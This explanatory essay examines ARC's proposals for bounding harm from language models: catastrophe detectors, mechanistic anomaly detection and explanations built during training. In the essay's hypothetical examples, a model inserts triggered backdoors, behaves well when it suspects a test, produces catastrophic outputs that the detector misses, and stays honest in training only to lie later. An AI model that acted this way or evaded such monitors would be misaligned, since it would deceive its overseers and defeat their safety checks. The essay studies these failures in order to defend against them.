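In the Max-of-K task, the only right answer for each input is its largest number, so the claim "this network always outputs the largest number" rules out every wrong output, whatever its cause. Suppose someone had hidden a mechanism in one of these networks that makes it output 7 on the input 12, 40, 3, 9. The brute-force check covers all 16.8 million possible inputs, so it would count that output as an error even if nobody suspected that the mechanism existed. The check misses a flaw only if the flaw never affects an answer.

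A language model has neither advantage. Nobody can list its inputs, and most requests have no single right answer. A contract, for example, has many good summaries and many harmful ones, and no formula separates them. Developers do have a formula for the score they use in the first stage of training, which measures how well the model predicts the next token of existing text. But a bound on that score wouldn't bound harm, because people write lies and buggy code, and a perfect predictor would reproduce both.

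The specification gap is the difference between what someone has stated and what they would want to rule out. Closing it for a language model would require a mathematical function that scores any output, or any resulting state of the world. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists such a function among the ingredients of ARC's plan and describes it as the most neglected part of the agenda. The function could be slow and impractical as long as it is well defined. One difficulty is that it has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good.

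### A detector for catastrophes

ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a scheme that replaces a list of named flaws with one broad property. The property is the verdict of the catastrophe detector, the program C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. Developers might build C from a group of language models that investigate whether the output is suspicious. They would then adjust an input distribution D to make

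E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

as large as possible, while training the model M to make it as small as possible.

A guarantee about stated behavior can cover flaws that nobody has named. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into code whenever a comment mentions a certain company. The search has to find inputs with such comments and C has to detect the hole, but nobody has to guess beforehand that the company's name triggers it.

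C may take much longer to run than M, so running C on every output in use may be impractical. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, describes how developers might get a slow but reliable C. They would have a trusted, weaker model spend a long time analyzing each action of an untrusted, stronger model. ARC thought this was possible but mostly treated it as a step toward methods that don't need a reliable C.

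A guarantee of this kind depends on what C misses. If H is the event that an output really is catastrophic, then

P(H) ≤ P(C = 1) + P(H and C = 0)

A proof or an estimate of how often C returns 1 doesn't cover the catastrophic outputs that C misses. Suppose one output in a million is catastrophic and C detects 99% of those. Training against C might reduce the rate of outputs it flags to one in a trillion but leave the rate of missed catastrophic outputs at one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the estimate. Training could also make missed outputs more common, because a model smarter than C might learn to produce catastrophic outputs that C misses. Testers could measure how often C detects catastrophic outputs, but only for the kinds they know how to produce.

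### Which inputs the search covers

The choice of input distribution D matters just as much. For the network that fails on a single 40-bit string, the expected failure rate is one in 1.1 trillion if D is uniform and 1 if D always produces that string. Finding the worst D therefore means finding that string, which is NP-hard for arbitrary networks.

Some triggers are beyond any practical search. ARC gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a search couldn't find them. ARC therefore wants D to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, such as prompts that contain the right factors. An estimate deduced from the weights might handle such a distribution, since it doesn't need an example input.

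A more immediate problem is that models recognize tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If that thought changes the model's behavior, a bound over test inputs need not hold in use.

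Suppose a model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and testers see no misbehavior in 1,000 runs. The usual calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. For those conditions, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 7%.

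A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on that thought. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that used interpretability tools to look for cases where test awareness shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic's judge model found such a link in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

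A formal proof that covered only test prompts wouldn't fix this. Developers could instead monitor the model in use, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Checking whether an output has its usual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require a description of the harm. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) set out the idea.

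1. Collect inputs on which people are confident that the model behaves well.
2. Explain, from the weights, why the model behaves as it does on these inputs.
3. When a new input x* arrives, measure how far the model's output f(x*) is from its average, E[f], and work out how much of that difference comes from the mechanisms in the explanation.
4. If they don't account for the difference, flag the output.

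ARC's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies. Whether to raise an alarm depends on how the model processes the input, so a strange input that the model handles in the usual way should not raise one.

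Suppose a network's output is the sum of an ordinary signal u and a neuron v that outputs 1 on the 40-bit trigger and 0 on everything else. On a million random inputs, v is almost certainly 0 every time, so the explanation attributes all the variation in the output to u. When the trigger appears, v adds 1 that the explanation doesn't account for. Sampling would have to find the trigger in advance, but this check only has to recognize it when it appears. ARC expects recognizing a trigger to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger.

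ARC also hopes to use anomaly detection to protect the catastrophe detector. Let A(x) be 1 if C clears the output for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to minimize

E[max(C(M(x)), A(x))]

so that fooling C would no longer help the model in training.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many kinds of detectors on language models deliberately trained to have quirks. The detectors used the models' internal features to flag test inputs that differed substantially from the training inputs. Some detectors distinguished the two sets of inputs very well on certain tasks, but none did so on everything. These results are for a simpler method than ARC's, since measuring how unusual a model's features are doesn't require explaining its normal behavior.

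### Where anomaly detection fails

ARC doesn't yet have an algorithm for its procedure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

The method could also raise too many false alarms. A model may use a new mechanism for harmless reasons, such as a user's first question about a new programming language. If a model answers a billion requests a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, people would have to review a million false alarms a day, perhaps to find one real failure. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher lists false positives among the objections that worry them most.

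The detector can also miss a failure that has the same cause as the model's normal behavior. Suppose a model answers honestly during training because honesty serves its long-term goal, and later lies for the same reason. In a less detailed explanation, both behaviors have the same cause, because the model did what served its goal each time. ARC hopes that a more detailed explanation would separate the two. In training, the answers vary with what the model believes while the decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas the lie comes from a change in that decision. Whether the detector raises an alarm depends on how detailed the explanation is, and nobody has a rule for choosing the right level of detail.

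The detector treats a flaw as normal if it is already active in the trusted examples. If a model subtly favors its developer's products in every answer, and the people who collected the examples didn't notice, the explanation of normal behavior will include the mechanism responsible, so the detector will never flag it.

An alarm can also come too late to help. ARC suggests shutting the system down after an alarm and retraining it on the flagged input, but notes that in some high-stakes situations the shutdown itself could cause a catastrophe.

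The most serious difficulty is that the detector needs a nearly complete explanation to start with. If the explanation leaves out something the model often does, the detector will keep raising false alarms about it. Anomaly detection is therefore a use for a completeness guarantee and can't replace one. The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

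### Recording structure while the network trains

ARC's current plan, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* set out in June 2026, is to build the explanation during training.

1. Monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs and have it estimate the chance of catastrophic failure.
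4. Train the model to reduce that estimate.

ARC believes it has to observe training because the finished weights could hide a mechanism that no efficient inspection would find.

*Competing with sampling* also limits the time spent writing the explanation to a fixed multiple of the training time. If writing it takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

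This route could cover causes that no human understands, because everything the model learns would also go into the advice. ARC gives the example of a model that discovers chemicals that improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer. If the model's plan involves these chemicals, the estimate of catastrophe should reflect the damage even if no human knows the chemistry. But someone must still have defined that kind of damage as a catastrophe, because this route doesn't determine what counts as harm.

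If the plan worked, it would also help with models that can detect when they are being tested. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, says that an explanation of why a model is accurate in training could be used to predict when the model will stop being accurate. For example, the explanation might show that the model gives true answers only when it detects signs that it is in training.

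### Facts that the explanation has to take as given

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of a network has to take some facts about the data as given. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did, and nothing inside the network explains this further. But if the explanation also takes as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it could miss a model that is only pretending.

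In a 2026 reply below the critique, an ARC researcher says the plan has changed and ARC now aims to explain everything that happens within a purely computational system. For example, if a chess program wins far less often after losing its queen, ARC wants to deduce the size of the effect without having the program play. ARC takes only facts about the outside data as given, and prefers the simplest set of them. "This model always behaves well when asked to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a poor choice of starting fact.

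This answer is good in principle because it gives a general reason for treating the two facts differently, but it is untested. According to the reply, ARC could test it fairly quickly, though only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

A related problem is that nobody can deduce facts about real inputs, such as how often people ask for help with homework, from a model's weights. ARC accepts sampling for such facts, reasoning that training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized the outside world in that way. Deliberate data poisoning would violate this assumption. According to the critique, generating the inputs with another model, as ARC has suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because that model has also learned from real data and needs an explanation too.

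The reply also acknowledges that the plan wouldn't guarantee the safety of every later system. If an aligned model builds another AI to do part of its work, the second AI might not be aligned.

### How far the training-time plan has come

So far, ARC has made the most progress on random networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, expects that following how training changes networks will be much harder.

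ARC had also hoped to strengthen the matching sampling principle. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep its own sum finite, which would make it faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents estimators that do this for several problems, but also reports a counterexample to the general conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample.

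The counterexample leaves the original principle standing, but the plan needs estimators that do much better than sampling on trained networks.

*Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Its author thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is about as easy as training the network. If ARC fails, the author sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

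### Which claims are within reach

The table shows which of the four kinds of claim each approach could support if it worked as its proponents hope.

| Approach | Performance | Circuit completeness | Probability | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe detector with a search over inputs | Yes, if the score is C's verdict | No | Yes, for outputs that C flags and inputs that D covers | Only if C recognizes every harm and the search covers every input |
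| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No | No, it needs a nearly complete explanation to start with | Only with a known miss rate, and then for the model and detector together | No, because harm that is part of normal behavior raises no alarm |
| Recording structure during training | Yes | Possibly, but perhaps in a form that people can't read | Yes, for a stated harm on described inputs | Only if someone can specify every harm |

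Recording structure during training has the widest potential reach but is the furthest from working on a language model. Of the three, only anomaly detection could flag a harm nobody has described, and only when an unusual mechanism produces it.

None of the three could show that a model does no harm unless people defined harm. Even with a full account of the weights, which would describe what the model does, people would still have to decide which of its effects are harmful.
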